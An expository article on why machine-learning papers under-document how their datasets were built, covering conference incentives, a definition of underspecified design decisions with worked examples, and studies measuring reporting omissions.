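# Why machine-learning papers under-describe their datasets: design decisions, publication incentives and peer review

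## The claim about datasets in machine-learning papers

In machine learning, a dataset is a collection of examples, such as photographs, sentences or tweets, used to train or test a program. The people who build it choose where the examples come from, throw some away, and usually get somebody to label the rest. Researchers often leave much of this out when they publish work that depends on a dataset. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) surveys the criticism of this practice.

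A common explanation is that the field's leading conferences reward new methods and seldom accept a paper that offers only a dataset, so authors squeeze their descriptions of the data into papers about something else. *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues, 2021) makes roughly this argument. Readers need some vocabulary to understand the argument and judge how much of it the paper supports with evidence.

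### Training data, test data, benchmarks and annotators

Most of the datasets at issue are used for supervised learning. A learning algorithm adjusts a program until its answers match those in the training data, a set of examples whose right answers people already know, or have at least agreed on. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (Geiger, Yu and colleagues, 2019) studies a typical case, in which researchers label tweets, for instance as hate speech or not, and use them to train a classifier that then labels new tweets by itself. Because a program can do well on examples it has already seen by memorising them, researchers hold some back as test data and score the program on those.

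A benchmark is a dataset with a fixed task and a fixed score, which many groups use to compare their systems. The best score so far is called the "state of the art", or SOTA. Paullada and colleagues define a task as a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs and an expected mapping from one to the other. Researchers can specify that mapping in words ("output a transcript of this speech") or through the input-output pairs in the dataset, and the two specifications can disagree. ImageNet, a very widely used collection of labelled photographs, allows one label per picture, and the labels came largely from workers indicating whether a given object was visible. The task in words is to recognise the object in the picture, but for some pictures the dataset's "right" answer is a thing half hidden in the background.

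Annotators, the people who attach labels, may be the paper's own authors, students, recruited experts, or crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Careful annotation resembles what social scientists call content analysis. The organisers write a scheme with definitions and borderline examples, train the annotators on it, have several people label the same items independently, measure how often they agree, and settle disagreements by vote or discussion. A full account of this can be long; Geiger and colleagues mention one set of guidelines, for annotating entities in English text, that runs to 72 single-spaced pages.

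### How the leading conferences choose papers

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, and a few of these have most of the prestige. NeurIPS (Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (International Conference on Learning Representations) cover the whole field. ACL (annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics) covers language, and CVPR (Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition) covers images.

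Institutions publicise how many papers they have at these meetings. The Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML, 2026) advertised 110 papers at that year's NeurIPS, 94 at the main conference and 16 at its workshops. Even journal papers can gain prestige from a conference, which a biologist would not expect. NeurIPS (2026) included 88 papers already accepted by journals in its programme, to bring them "increased visibility".

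Rules differ a little between conferences and from year to year, but those of NeurIPS are representative. NeurIPS (2026) allows main-track papers nine pages of content, including figures and tables. References, technical appendices and a compulsory checklist do not count towards the limit. Authors submit anonymously and do not learn who the reviewers are. Each reviewer rates the paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and gives an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). Reviewers may read the supplementary material but do not have to.

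The authors then reply to the reviews. An area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of papers and their reviewers, weighs the exchange and recommends a decision, which the scores alone do not determine. In *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026), the NeurIPS organisers tell area chairs that their judgment in weighing reviews "largely determines our program". Senior area chairs check that the area chairs apply similar standards.

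Major machine-learning conferences accept about one in four submissions of all kinds, so a claim that they rarely accept dataset papers has to be compared with that rate. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the main track of NeurIPS 2025 accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions, or 24.52%. ICLR (2026) accepted 5,355 of 19,525 and gives its rate as 27.4%, which counts 5,042 withdrawn papers as failures. Among papers that reached a decision, the rate was about 39%.

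### The claim and the vicious circle

Hutchinson and colleagues, eight researchers at Google, wrote their paper for FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. They mainly proposed that people who build datasets should keep the kinds of documents software engineers keep, one for each of five stages of the work. The claim about publishing comes earlier, in one sentence of a passage on how undervalued data work is.

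That sentence contains two assertions and a guess. The first assertion is that publications solely about datasets rarely get through review at top-tier venues (conferences or journals). The second is that critical design decisions about datasets frequently go underspecified, which means, roughly, that a reader cannot tell what the builders did or why. The guess is that this happens "perhaps due to the imperative to squeeze dataset details into methods-oriented papers". A methods paper claims a model, an algorithm or a training technique as its contribution, while a dataset paper claims the dataset.

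The guess is that a group builds a dataset because it needs one, but expects reviewers to reject a paper about it. The group therefore submits a paper about a model, with the dataset as a secondary part. Because the paper's nine pages must also cover the model, the experiments and the comparisons with earlier systems, the description of the data would shrink to a few paragraphs.

At least under the current NeurIPS rules, there is a problem for the explanation that papers omit these details for lack of space. Appendices do not count toward the page limit, so a group could describe its annotation in full there, though it could not count on reviewers reading it. If lack of space were the only reason, the details should appear in appendices.

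Hutchinson and colleagues also offer a broader explanation, which they call a vicious circle. Benchmarks measure the differences between learning algorithms, so researchers focus on the algorithms and document them. They treat the benchmark itself as a fixed measuring instrument and see little need to explain it. This low regard for datasets leads to poor documentation, which lowers the regard further as people come to take the datasets for granted.

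They cite several signs that the field holds data work in low regard. New algorithmic results on benchmarks win prizes and applause, while collecting, cleaning and annotating data earns few accolades. Data work is often an unpaid addition to someone's existing job, and machine-learning textbooks give data little or no space. They also find it odd that the field can prize a dataset but think little of the work of making it. A benchmark becomes more valuable as more people use it, since each new result is one more to compare with.

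Machine-learning papers may under-describe their datasets because authors lack the room, or because authors have no reason to describe them. Both explanations can be true at once, but ten extra pages would solve only the first problem.

Hutchinson and colleagues argue that low regard produces poor documentation, which in turn lowers regard. This is a plausible explanation of how a research culture works, but they cite no measurement of either effect.

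### What the claim rested on

The only source the authors cite for the assertion about reviewers is an essay by Benjamin Heinzerling, a researcher in language processing. The online magazine The Gradient published it in 2019 as *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived*, and the authors cite a 2020 version in the *Journal of Cognitive Science*. Most of the essay is about language models that get high scores by exploiting accidental cues in the test data. Heinzerling's remarks on how reviewers treat dataset papers are brief, and he introduces them with the word "Anecdotally".

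He may well be right, since people who submit and review papers for years do notice patterns. But he discusses only the ACL family of language conferences, and he gives no count of dataset papers submitted, accepted or rejected. His remarks are therefore weak evidence about top-tier venues in general, which include the big vision and machine-learning conferences.

The claim about underspecified decisions is better supported. As an example, the authors cite a measurement by Geiger and colleagues, who read papers on classifiers trained on Twitter data. They recorded whether each paper reported details such as who labelled the data, what instructions the labellers had, and whether several people labelled the same items. Reporting varied widely, and "no information" was among the most common entries for some questions.

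Geiger and colleagues drew most of their papers at random from 494 they had found through a keyword search of the preprint repository arXiv, and added 29 from Scopus, a database of peer-reviewed work. They say that the arXiv papers are probably not representative of machine-learning research, and that many had not been peer reviewed.

They were also application papers, which used machine learning to study public health or politics, or to find hate speech. Geiger and colleagues contrast them with papers at machine-learning venues, where researchers are usually expected to use a standard public dataset and compare scores on it.

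The study documents omissions where the supposed cause, pressure to present a new method to a top conference, is probably weak, though some authors may have had such a conference in mind. If anything, this counts slightly against that explanation, because people leave out details of their labelling even when nobody is forcing them to write about a new algorithm.

Hutchinson and colleagues cited slightly less evidence than was available. At about the same time, a survey by Paullada and colleagues pointed to the same Twitter study and also to 2020 work on facial-analysis datasets, whose builders had widely failed to specify how annotators assigned gender and racial categories. The survey is not independent of Hutchinson and colleagues' paper, though, because Emily Denton and Alex Hanna co-wrote both. Geiger, Cope and colleagues published a second, separate measurement in a follow-up, *"Garbage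 In, Garbage Out" Revisited*, in June 2021, too late to inform the claim.

### Five premises

The explanation may still be true, but this does mean that it was mostly untested when it was published and that its parts need separate tests. The explanation and the remedies that usually accompany it consist of five premises.

1. Authors leave out decisions about how they built their datasets. Checking this means reading a sample of papers against a fixed list of questions, preferably papers from the top conferences, along with their appendices and any code the authors released.

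2. The omissions matter. Plenty of missing details are harmless. A harmful one would show itself when somebody follows the published description and ends up with a materially different dataset, or when outsiders try to examine a dataset for errors or offensive material and cannot find out what they need to know.

3. Publication incentives cause the omissions. This is the part that carries the "perhaps". Authors might also have kept no records, or think the details dull, or have legal reasons for keeping quiet, and any of these would leave the same gap on the page.

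4. Reviewers disfavour papers whose contribution is a dataset. A shortage of such papers in the proceedings is weak evidence, since researchers may simply submit few of them. Better evidence would compare acceptance rates, ideally for papers of similar quality.

5. Better venues or documentation rules would mend the problem. A remedy can fail even when the diagnosis is right. NeurIPS (2026) has a separate track for evaluations and datasets, on the same timetable as the main track and with the same overall reviewing process. That should help if hostile reviewers were the obstacle, and much less if the builders of a dataset never wrote down their reasons. Documentation rules have a weakness of their own. Hutchinson and colleagues warn against justifications that builders compose after the fact, and a form that falls due on the day of submission is a good way to get them.

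## What a dataset design decision is, and when it is underspecified

A dataset design decision is a choice, made while building a dataset, that affects its contents. The layout of the annotators' screen counts because it can change the labels they give, but the dataset's name doesn't.

### From purpose to release

*Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) assumes that any annotation project begins with the question of how people will use the system trained on the labels. Hutchinson and colleagues would class this purpose as a requirement (what data somebody needs, and why) and reserve the word "design" for how to get that data. But a different purpose usually leads to different data, so readers need to know the purpose too.

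The dataset's designers then have to turn the purpose into a task with definite right answers. In natural language inference, a program labels a pair of sentences by whether the second follows from the first ("entailment"), conflicts with it ("contradiction") or does neither ("neutral"). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) gives the example of one sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. They contradict each other if they describe the same event, but the right label is neutral if they might describe different ones. Most datasets for the task assume that both sentences describe the same event. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) lists pairs that models trained on such datasets label as contradictions, though the right label is neutral or can't be determined.

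The next choice is a source. Much of the text that trains language models comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. WebText, which OpenAI collected to train its model GPT-2, contained only pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma (roughly, net upvotes). *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes this and other recipes alongside the one for FineWeb, a collection of 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Common Crawl. Common Crawl itself offers a choice between raw pages and a text-only version. The FineWeb team extracted its own text from the raw pages because the text-only files kept too many menus.

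Most dataset builders label only a sample of what a source offers. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) took 3,000 tweets from a corpus of 25,000 that an earlier project had labelled for hate speech and offensive language. They grouped the corpus by how the earlier annotators had voted and sampled from every group, to ensure they included tweets that people disagreed about. A simple random sample would have roughly matched the mix of votes in the corpus.

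C4, an older collection of web text, dropped every line that did not end in a punctuation mark. Penedo and colleagues found that this rule alone removes about 30% of tokens, and did not use it. Deduplication, the removal of copies and near-copies, changed the size of their dataset even more. The team had 96 dated snapshots of Common Crawl. Removing duplicates across all of them left 4 trillion tokens, while removing duplicates only within each snapshot left 20 trillion. The team expected deduplicating across all snapshots to work better, but models trained on the result scored hardly higher than models trained with the duplicates left in. In one old snapshot, the 10% of text that remained contained more advertisements and lists of keywords than the 90% that was removed.

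The builders also need a set of labels. The earlier tweet project made annotators choose between hate speech and offensive language. Kern and colleagues thought this too restrictive and let annotators choose both, which changes the label of any tweet that is both.

They then tested how much the layout of the annotation screen affects the labels. They recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific, a crowdwork platform, gave everyone the same definitions, and randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts. When the questions about hate speech and offensive language shared a screen, annotators marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech. When annotators labeled all their tweets for hate speech before labeling any for offensive language, they marked 33.5%. Models trained on the five sets of labels differed less, with average accuracy at detecting offensive language ranging from 77.2%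 to 80.2%.

When annotators disagree about an item, its label can be settled by majority vote or by a rule that gives more weight to annotators who seem reliable. *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025) compares a rule of each type on the same annotations of Indian traffic photographs. Models trained on the majority-vote labels did better.

MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers have used as a benchmark for more than 25 years, illustrates the choice of a train/test split. Its images came from NIST, a US standards agency. Census Bureau employees wrote NIST's training digits, and high-school students wrote its test digits, which were much harder to recognize. Yadav and Bottou (2019) recount in *Cold Case* how the builders of MNIST mixed the two groups to make the training and test sets alike. The builders also put digits from the first 250 students in the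 training set and digits from the other 250 in the test set. If they had shuffled the students' digits without regard to writer, the same person's handwriting could have appeared in both sets.

Finally, builders decide what to release and whether to change it later. The MNIST team made 60,000 test digits but distributed only 10,000, and the rest are lost. Paullada and colleagues report that ImageNet's maintainers removed a large portion of the collection after critics found slurs among its labels for people. A researcher who writes "we used ImageNet" without giving a version may therefore mean the collection from before or after the removal.

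### What the published record has to settle

The published record of a dataset consists of the paper, its appendices and supplementary files, any documentation, and any construction code the builders released. A design decision is underspecified when two or more procedures fit that record but would produce materially different datasets, or when the record gives no reason for the choice. The record can therefore omit what the builders did, how to repeat it, or why they did it that way.

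Suppose a team writes, "We removed duplicates with MinHash." MinHash is a method that turns the short runs of words in a document into a list of numbers (hashes) and treats documents with enough matching hashes as copies. A reader could not repeat this step without knowing the number of hashes, which varies widely between text datasets. It was 10 per document for The Pile, 112 for FineWeb and 9,000 for RefinedWeb. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that less aggressive settings, such as The Pile's, removed fewer duplicates and led to worse models. The reader also can't tell why the team chose its settings. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues give the settings, publish the code and report the experiments behind the choice.

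Reasons are probably the easiest of these to lose. Hutchinson and colleagues point out that people can often work out what somebody did from digital traces, so the most important thing to record at the time is why they did it. Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens* that professional data curators already define their reasons for each stage and follow a written policy on what to keep and discard.

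### A missing vote threshold

Suppose researchers collect 1,000 candidate photographs for a benchmark and show each one to ten annotators, who approve or reject it as an example of its label. At least seven annotators approve 500 of the photographs, five or six approve another 300, and fewer than five approve the remaining 200. The researchers keep some of the photographs and write in their paper only that "annotators verified the images".

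That sentence would be true whether they had required seven votes or five. Suppose classifier A is right on 90% of the first 500 photographs and 60% of the next 300, while classifier B is right on 88% of the first group and 70% of the second.

| Rule | Images kept | A: correct | A: accuracy | B: correct | B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least seven votes of ten | 500 | 450 | 90% | 440 | 88% |
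| At least five votes of ten | 800 | 630 | 78.75% | 650 | 81.25% |

Neither classifier has changed, but under the five-vote rule A loses 11.25 points and B overtakes it. A's score falls because it is worse at the photographs that people disagree about. Somebody who rebuilt the benchmark with the five-vote rule, not knowing that the original had used seven, might instead conclude that A had merely memorised the kind of picture in the first version.

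The numbers are invented, but real thresholds can matter this much. Paullada and colleagues report that researchers who rebuilt ImageNet got vastly different datasets when they used different thresholds for annotator agreement. A threshold can also apply to a program's score instead of a count of votes. FineWeb-Edu, for example, is a subset of FineWeb that keeps pages with a high enough score for educational quality. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a minimum score of 3 keeps 1.3 trillion tokens and a minimum of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion.

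### Problems that resemble underspecification

A dataset can be fully documented even when the data is unavailable. For example, a hospital could describe exactly how it assembled a set of scans and still have to keep the scans private.

Wrong or inconsistent labels are also a separate problem from underspecification, since annotators can produce them even when everyone can read the rules. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), people used written rules to grade images by how much the clouds hid the view. When the study's reference annotator returned to 232 images after three months, they changed 54% of the exact labels.

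*Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) uses the word "underspecification" for vagueness in annotators' instructions, such as guidelines that don't say at what time a statement has to be true. But if a team publishes vague guidelines in full, the reader still knows exactly what the annotators read, so the instructions are fully documented even if the labels have problems.

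Leakage means that information from the test data gets into the training data, as when both contain the same person's handwriting. A split can leak even if the paper documents it perfectly, but if the description is too loose, nobody can check the split for leaks.

Secrecy is a possible cause of underspecification. Penedo and colleagues note that developers often treat their methods for curating training data as trade secrets. They also describe the deduplication of OpenAI's WebText as "unspecified". That decision is underspecified whether or not OpenAI meant to hide the method.

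An underspecified design decision is most easily confused with an underspecified training pipeline, a well-known use of the same word. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that score about equally well on held-out test data but may behave very differently in use. Sometimes the models differ only in their random seed, the arbitrary number that fixes a model's starting point. The team found underspecified pipelines in medical imaging, language processing and several other applications.

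Both ideas resemble a system of equations with more unknowns than equations, in that several solutions satisfy every stated condition. D'Amour and colleagues describe several models that all achieve a good test score, whereas an underspecified dataset could have been built in several ways that all agree with the published record. Better documentation of the data does not help with the first problem, because it arises even when everyone trains on the same files.

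### Hard cases

Anyone can download MNIST, but the exact steps that produced its digits had been lost when Yadav and Bottou tried to recreate the dataset from two published paragraphs. The instructions for selecting digits were fairly precise, although following them gave one eight too few and one zero too many, which turned out to be a duplicate that the builders had removed. The description of the image processing was much vaguer, with no details on how to crop the scans, shrink them to size or round the coordinates when centring them. Yadav and Bottou got close to the released digits by repeatedly comparing their own with them and adjusting their code.

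Under this definition, a design decision can be underspecified even when the dataset's files have been released. Researchers can compare two classifiers on MNIST using only the files, but they need to know the procedure used to make the dataset if they want to add new digits of the same kind.

The opposite case is a decision published with full code but no reasons. The definition counts this as underspecified too, because people adapt datasets and need the reasons to do so. This is more open to dispute, since anyone can run the code and get the same dataset. For *Primus* (2025), a collection of cybersecurity text, the team filtered FineWeb for relevant pages and found many duplicates in the result. They knew that the FineWeb team had left these in because deduplicating each snapshot separately gave better models. That experiment used a vastly larger collection, so the Primus team ran its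 own, in which a model trained on deduplicated text did significantly better on cybersecurity questions. The code alone would have shown them that FineWeb keeps such duplicates, but not whether anyone had tried removing them. The later *FineWeb2* (2025), which covers many languages, also departs from FineWeb by removing duplicates globally within each language.

The reason for a design decision can be mundane. The RefinedWeb team split its crawl into 100 parts before deduplicating because it lacked the computing power to process the whole crawl at once. People also make some decisions without realizing it. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) recommends listing all the decisions in a machine-learning system, partly because this reveals the implicit ones. "We kept the software's default setting" is an acceptable entry in such a list.

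Some procedures depend on a search engine or a web page that has since changed. If the builders recorded the engine, the queries, the date and the rule for picking results, only one procedure fits the record, and the decision is fully specified. Repeating it today would still give different data, so the dataset can't be rebuilt exactly. Preventing that loss would have required a saved copy rather than a fuller description. Common Crawl's dated snapshots serve this purpose for FineWeb, since other teams can start from the same pages. If the authors write only "we collected images from the web", the decision is underspecified whether or not the web has changed.

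Labels from an unnamed version of a language model are an easier case, because there is direct evidence of how much the version matters. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label the same 3,000 tweets that Kern and colleagues had used. On average, GPT-5.4 marked 18.6% of them as hate speech and GPT-4o-mini marked 39.8%. The prompt's format also mattered. Across all combinations of model and format, the share ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, a much wider range than human annotators had produced with their five screens.

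Machine labels can change with the format even when the model gives mostly the same answers on repeated runs. Authors sometimes defend their labels by repeating a run, but this doesn't test the effect of format. Reiter and colleagues measured both kinds of agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The median kappa was 0.91 between repeated runs, but 0.76 when the format changed and the model stayed the same. A record therefore needs to include the model, its version, the prompt, and whether the tweets were labelled one at a time or in batches. Penedo and colleagues name the model that scored pages for FineWeb-Edu (Llama-3-70B-Instruct) and print the prompt in an appendix.

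### Which omissions matter

The definition includes the word "materially" to exclude trivial omissions, since no paper can state everything. An omission is material if two reasonable readings of the record could lead to different conclusions, for instance about which of two classifiers is better. To check this, one lists the procedures a competent reader might take the paper to describe, works out the result under each with everything else held fixed, and sees whether the conclusion changes.

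By this test, most of what the MNIST builders left out was immaterial, at least for ordinary uses. Yadav and Bottou trained a network on their imperfect reconstruction, and it misclassified 0.81% of the official test digits, compared with 0.82% for the same network trained on the originals. But one small omission was material, because a rounding error left the original digits half a pixel off centre on average, and models trained on correctly centred digits do substantially worse on the standard test. A careful person following the published description would have centred the digits correctly.

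Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026), in *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, offer a way to put numbers on such comparisons. They start from multiverse analysis, in which researchers repeat an analysis under every reasonable combination of choices. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) had already brought the technique into machine learning. To find how much one decision matters, Rewolinski and colleagues fix all the other choices, run the analysis with each option for that decision, and measure how far apart the results are. They do the same for every other combination of the remaining choices and then summarise:

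$$\text{importance of decision } i = \Lambda_{b}\Big(\Phi\big(\{f(1,b),\, f(2,b),\, \dots\}\big)\Big)$$

Here *b* is one fixed combination of the other choices, and *f*(*j*, *b*) is the result of choosing option *j* for decision *i*. Φ is a measure of spread, such as the range, and Λ is a summary, such as the average or the maximum.

In the photograph example, classifier A's result has a range of 11.25 points across the two voting rules. Suppose the builders also had to decide whether to discard blurred photographs, and that discarding them reduces the range to 1.25 points. The average importance of the voting rule is then 6.25 points and the maximum is 11.25. A reader who knows neither the voting rule nor whether the builders discarded the blurred photographs should worry about the maximum.

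Whether a spread is material depends on the reader's question. A gap of 11 points makes no difference to someone who only wants to know whether A beats guessing, but half a point can decide which system is state of the art.

Some design decisions that look important turn out to matter little. In *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find faulty images in datasets, the ranking of methods stayed the same for every minimum number of annotators per image up to ten. At a minimum of 15, one ranking changed, but only about 1% of the images had that many annotators. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compares rules for combining simulated votes. With three votes per item, a majority vote and a reliability-weighted vote tied in 29 of 30 comparisons. With seven votes, the weighted rule led by 0.6 points.

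Omissions about machine labelling look more serious. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from social science with 18 language models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even with the best models tested, a reasonable choice of model and prompt led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. Prompt wording explained very little of this risk on average. In the worst case, though, a researcher could produce a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no effect existed by picking among the models and a handful of rephrased prompts. The study measured errors in statistical tests rather than benchmark rankings, so the percentages may not carry over to machine-learning papers. The results still suggest that authors should name the model and print the prompt, which takes almost no effort.

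The materiality test can require a lot of computation. Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 models to compare their options, which took an estimated 80,000 hours of processor time on high-end chips. Builders can also test only the uses they think of, and Hutchinson and colleagues warn that nobody can predict what people will later do with a dataset. For voting rules, builders can avoid both problems with little effort by releasing every annotator's vote, along with the images they rejected. Readers can then apply whichever threshold they like and see whether it matters. Kern and colleagues did much the same when they published all 44,900 of their individual annotations.

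## How much papers leave out

Studies that count what papers leave out give direct evidence of what authors reported, but only indirect evidence of what they did. If a paper contains nothing about annotator training, there may have been none, or the authors may have run a week of practice sessions and thought them too uninteresting to report.

### Application papers up to 2019

Geiger and colleagues' study of Twitter classifiers, which Hutchinson and colleagues cited, is now a historical baseline. The team read 164 papers, 74 of which had made new human labels. In 18 of the 74 (24%), they found nothing about who did the labelling. In 33 (45%) they could not find the number of annotators, and in 35 (47%) they could not tell whether the annotators had any instructions. Eight papers linked to the labelled data. None of the eleven papers that used crowdworkers mentioned pay.

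Authors rarely write that they skipped a step, which makes omissions hard to interpret. Thirty-seven papers clearly reported that several people had labelled the same items, three clearly reported that they hadn't, and 34 were unclear. So between 50% and 96% of these projects used overlapping annotators. Geiger and colleagues think it quite likely that authors who didn't mention overlap hadn't used it, but they also found a paper that reported a measure of agreement between annotators without stating that two people had labelled the same item.

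Five students read every paper separately, and the team then discussed its disagreements. Before discussion, all the readers agreed 66.7% of the time in the first round and 84.8% in the second. The second figure is inflated because as few as two people reread each paper, and they had a summary of the first-round answers.

In their 2021 follow-up, Geiger and colleagues moved beyond Twitter and randomly sampled 200 papers from three groups of disciplines: life and biomedical sciences, physical and environmental sciences, and social sciences and humanities. The papers dated from 2013 to 2018, and 141 of them presented a new classifier. The researchers reported that 26.7% of these 141 had created new human-labelled data, though their table gives 38 of 141, or 27.0%. Another seven probably had too, which left 45 to examine closely.

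On several questions these papers were worse than the Twitter ones. In 19 of the 45 (42%), the readers found nothing about who had labelled the data, and in 29 (64%) they found no number of annotators. For about two-thirds of the 45, they could answer fewer than half of their questions about the labelling. For 39 of the 141 classifiers, the authors did not even say whether people or machines had produced the labels, and the readers had to infer from context that people had.

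Geiger and colleagues also scored each of the 45 papers by the share of applicable questions they could answer from it. Journal articles averaged 0.53 and conference papers 0.31. As possible reasons, the researchers suggest that conference papers may be shorter and usually go through only one cycle of review. The difference fits the idea that authors leave out details for lack of room. It is statistically significant, but it rests on 33 journal articles and 12 conference papers, all of which apply machine learning to other fields, so it is weak evidence about machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS or CVPR.

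Agreement between readers was lower this time. The readers all gave the same first answer only 48.0% of the time, and a single reader's first answer matched the team's final one 73.1% of the time. Most disagreements happened because one reader spotted a detail that others had missed, and the others usually changed their answers once they saw it. A person reading alone will therefore tend to record too many omissions. Several of the later studies used one reader per dataset, so the percentages of omissions they report are probably somewhat too high.

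### Papers written for a dataset track

In 2021 NeurIPS opened a separate track for papers about datasets and benchmarks. These papers can use their full length to describe the data because they don't also have to present a new algorithm. If lack of space were the main reason papers leave out details about their data, these papers should leave out very little.

*A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2024) examined 238 papers that introduced datasets, covering all of those from 2021 and 2022 and a random 80 of the 193 from 2023. Two of the researchers developed the categories on 30 papers, then coded the rest, periodically checking each other's labels and settling hard cases by consensus.

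They found that how well an outsider could trace a dataset depended on where it came from. In 72 papers, researchers had collected the data themselves, directly from people or surroundings, and they generally described their cameras, sensors or web forms at length. Most of the problems were in the 136 papers (57%) that used data somebody else had already recorded. These papers described the data as "exported", "collected" or "requested", and a reader often couldn't tell whether this meant downloading a finished file or scraping web pages, which normally need cleaning afterwards. The criteria for selecting items by hand and details of the processing were sometimes missing too.

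Wu and colleagues found that filtering was often unclear, but they don't count how many papers had this problem because they wanted to describe the range of practices rather than measure how common each one was. They do give a count for crowdworkers, where 13 of 41 papers didn't name the platform.

A second assessment of the same track looks much more favourable at first. In *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS*, Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues (2024) scored datasets on 18 elements of documentation, drawn from the practice of archivists and data curators. Each element has a minimum standard, which a dataset passes or fails, and a standard of excellence. They refined the scheme on 30 datasets, then applied it to 30 more, spread evenly over 2021 to 2023. In this second round, the descriptions of data collection, processing and annotation each met the minimum standard 93% of the time.

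The two results are compatible, because Bhardwaj and colleagues' minimum standard is much easier to meet than the requirement that outsiders be able to trace what happened. Every dataset passed the minimum for "reliability", for example, usually because its authors described what the data represented. Many fell short of excellence because nobody else could check the description, as when authors released screen captures without access to the source videos. More than half the datasets met the minimum standard on 14 of the 18 elements, but more than half earned full marks for excellence on only one.

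Nearly all papers in this track include some description of data processing, but it may be as vague as "annotators verified the images".

Overall pass rates ran from 39% for the worst dataset to 86% for the best, but they need careful interpretation. Every dataset failed two elements that are not needed to rebuild it: a statement of how the authors' backgrounds had shaped the work, and a numerical estimate of its environmental footprint. Those two failures limited the highest possible score to 89%.

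Two of four reviewers scored each dataset in the final round. Their agreement was high, with a median intraclass correlation of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement). The reviewers discussed their disagreements and could revise their scores, which may have raised the agreement.

### Comparison with data journals

Other sciences have data journals, whose articles describe a dataset and don't have to report a finding based on it. In *On the Readiness of Scientific Data Papers*, Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot (2024) compared 4,041 articles from two of these journals, *Scientific Data* and *Data in Brief*, with 232 dataset papers from the NeurIPS track. They used a language model to search each paper for 14 kinds of information that machine-learning researchers have asked for.

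Papers in data journals did worse than machine-learning papers on most of the items that authors often leave out. One might expect them to do better if machine-learning researchers' enthusiasm for methods were the main reason for poor descriptions.

| Information present | Data journals | NeurIPS track |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on what the data can be used for | 8.1% | 65.1% |
| Plan for maintaining the dataset | 0.4% | 53.9% |
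| Tools used for annotation | 73.7% | 95.6% |
| How anyone checked the labels | 30.5% or 45.8% | 61.2% |
| Profile of the annotators | 3.6% | 2.2% |
| Profile of the people who collected the data | 3.9% | 2.6% |
| Profile of the people whom the data describe | 64.2% | 37.6% |

(The paper gives both figures for checking labels in data journals. The rows on annotation leave out papers without any, and the last row leaves out datasets that aren't about people.)

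What authors document depends partly on what they are asked. In their guidelines, the two journals ask about the data's uses and how the authors collected it, and over 95% of their articles cover both. NeurIPS encouraged authors to attach documentation based on templates that cover limits and maintenance, and Giner-Miguelez and colleagues included these attachments when they searched the papers. The clearest exception in the journals' favour is the profile of the people the data describe. The researchers attribute this to medical research, where describing patients is routine.

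Almost no papers in either group profile the annotators. The 2.2% in this table is consistent with the 76% of Twitter papers that named some source of labels, because a profile requires more detail than Geiger and colleagues looked for. For example, "We hired workers on Mechanical Turk" names a source of labels without giving the workers' age, country or qualifications.

The language model was less accurate on annotation than on most other topics. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues checked about 1% of their sample by hand and found that the model was right about whether a paper covered limits and social concerns 94.6% of the time. Its accuracy was 83.8% on whether there was an annotation process and 72.2% on whether anyone had checked the labels. It sometimes misclassified ordinary data handling, such as cutting up recordings and numbering the pieces, as annotation.

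The model may also have counted papers as having annotation when they had none. It found some annotation process in 98% of the NeurIPS papers, while Wu and colleagues found human annotators in 91 of 238 papers (38%) from the same track and years. Automatic labelling must account for some of the gap, but probably not all of it. If many of the papers the model counted had no annotation, the table's annotation percentages are based on the wrong group of papers.

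Three studies of this track differ on how many papers come with dataset documentation, in large part because they count different things as documentation. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues found attached documentation for 91% of the papers. Wu and colleagues looked specifically for a datasheet, a document that answers set questions about a dataset, and found one in 48% to 62% of papers, depending on the year. They regard this as a lower bound because they searched only the submitted material. Bhardwaj and colleagues also accepted other structured formats, and found that the share of papers with documentation fell from 80% in 2021 to 50% in 2023.

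### The datasets behind highly cited papers

All of these studies treat every paper alike, though a gap in the record of ImageNet affects far more research than a gap in the record of a dataset that nobody uses. A group at Delft University of Technology has therefore started from highly cited papers, in work that comes out of an undergraduate course. For the first publication from this work, *Annotation Practices in Societally Impactful Machine Learning Applications* (Sav, Demetriou and Liem, 2023), one person read the 100 most cited recent papers on recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. Only 14 used any human annotations, since most of the field relies on records of what people rated or bought. Four of the 14 did not indicate who the annotators were, and none mentioned training them.

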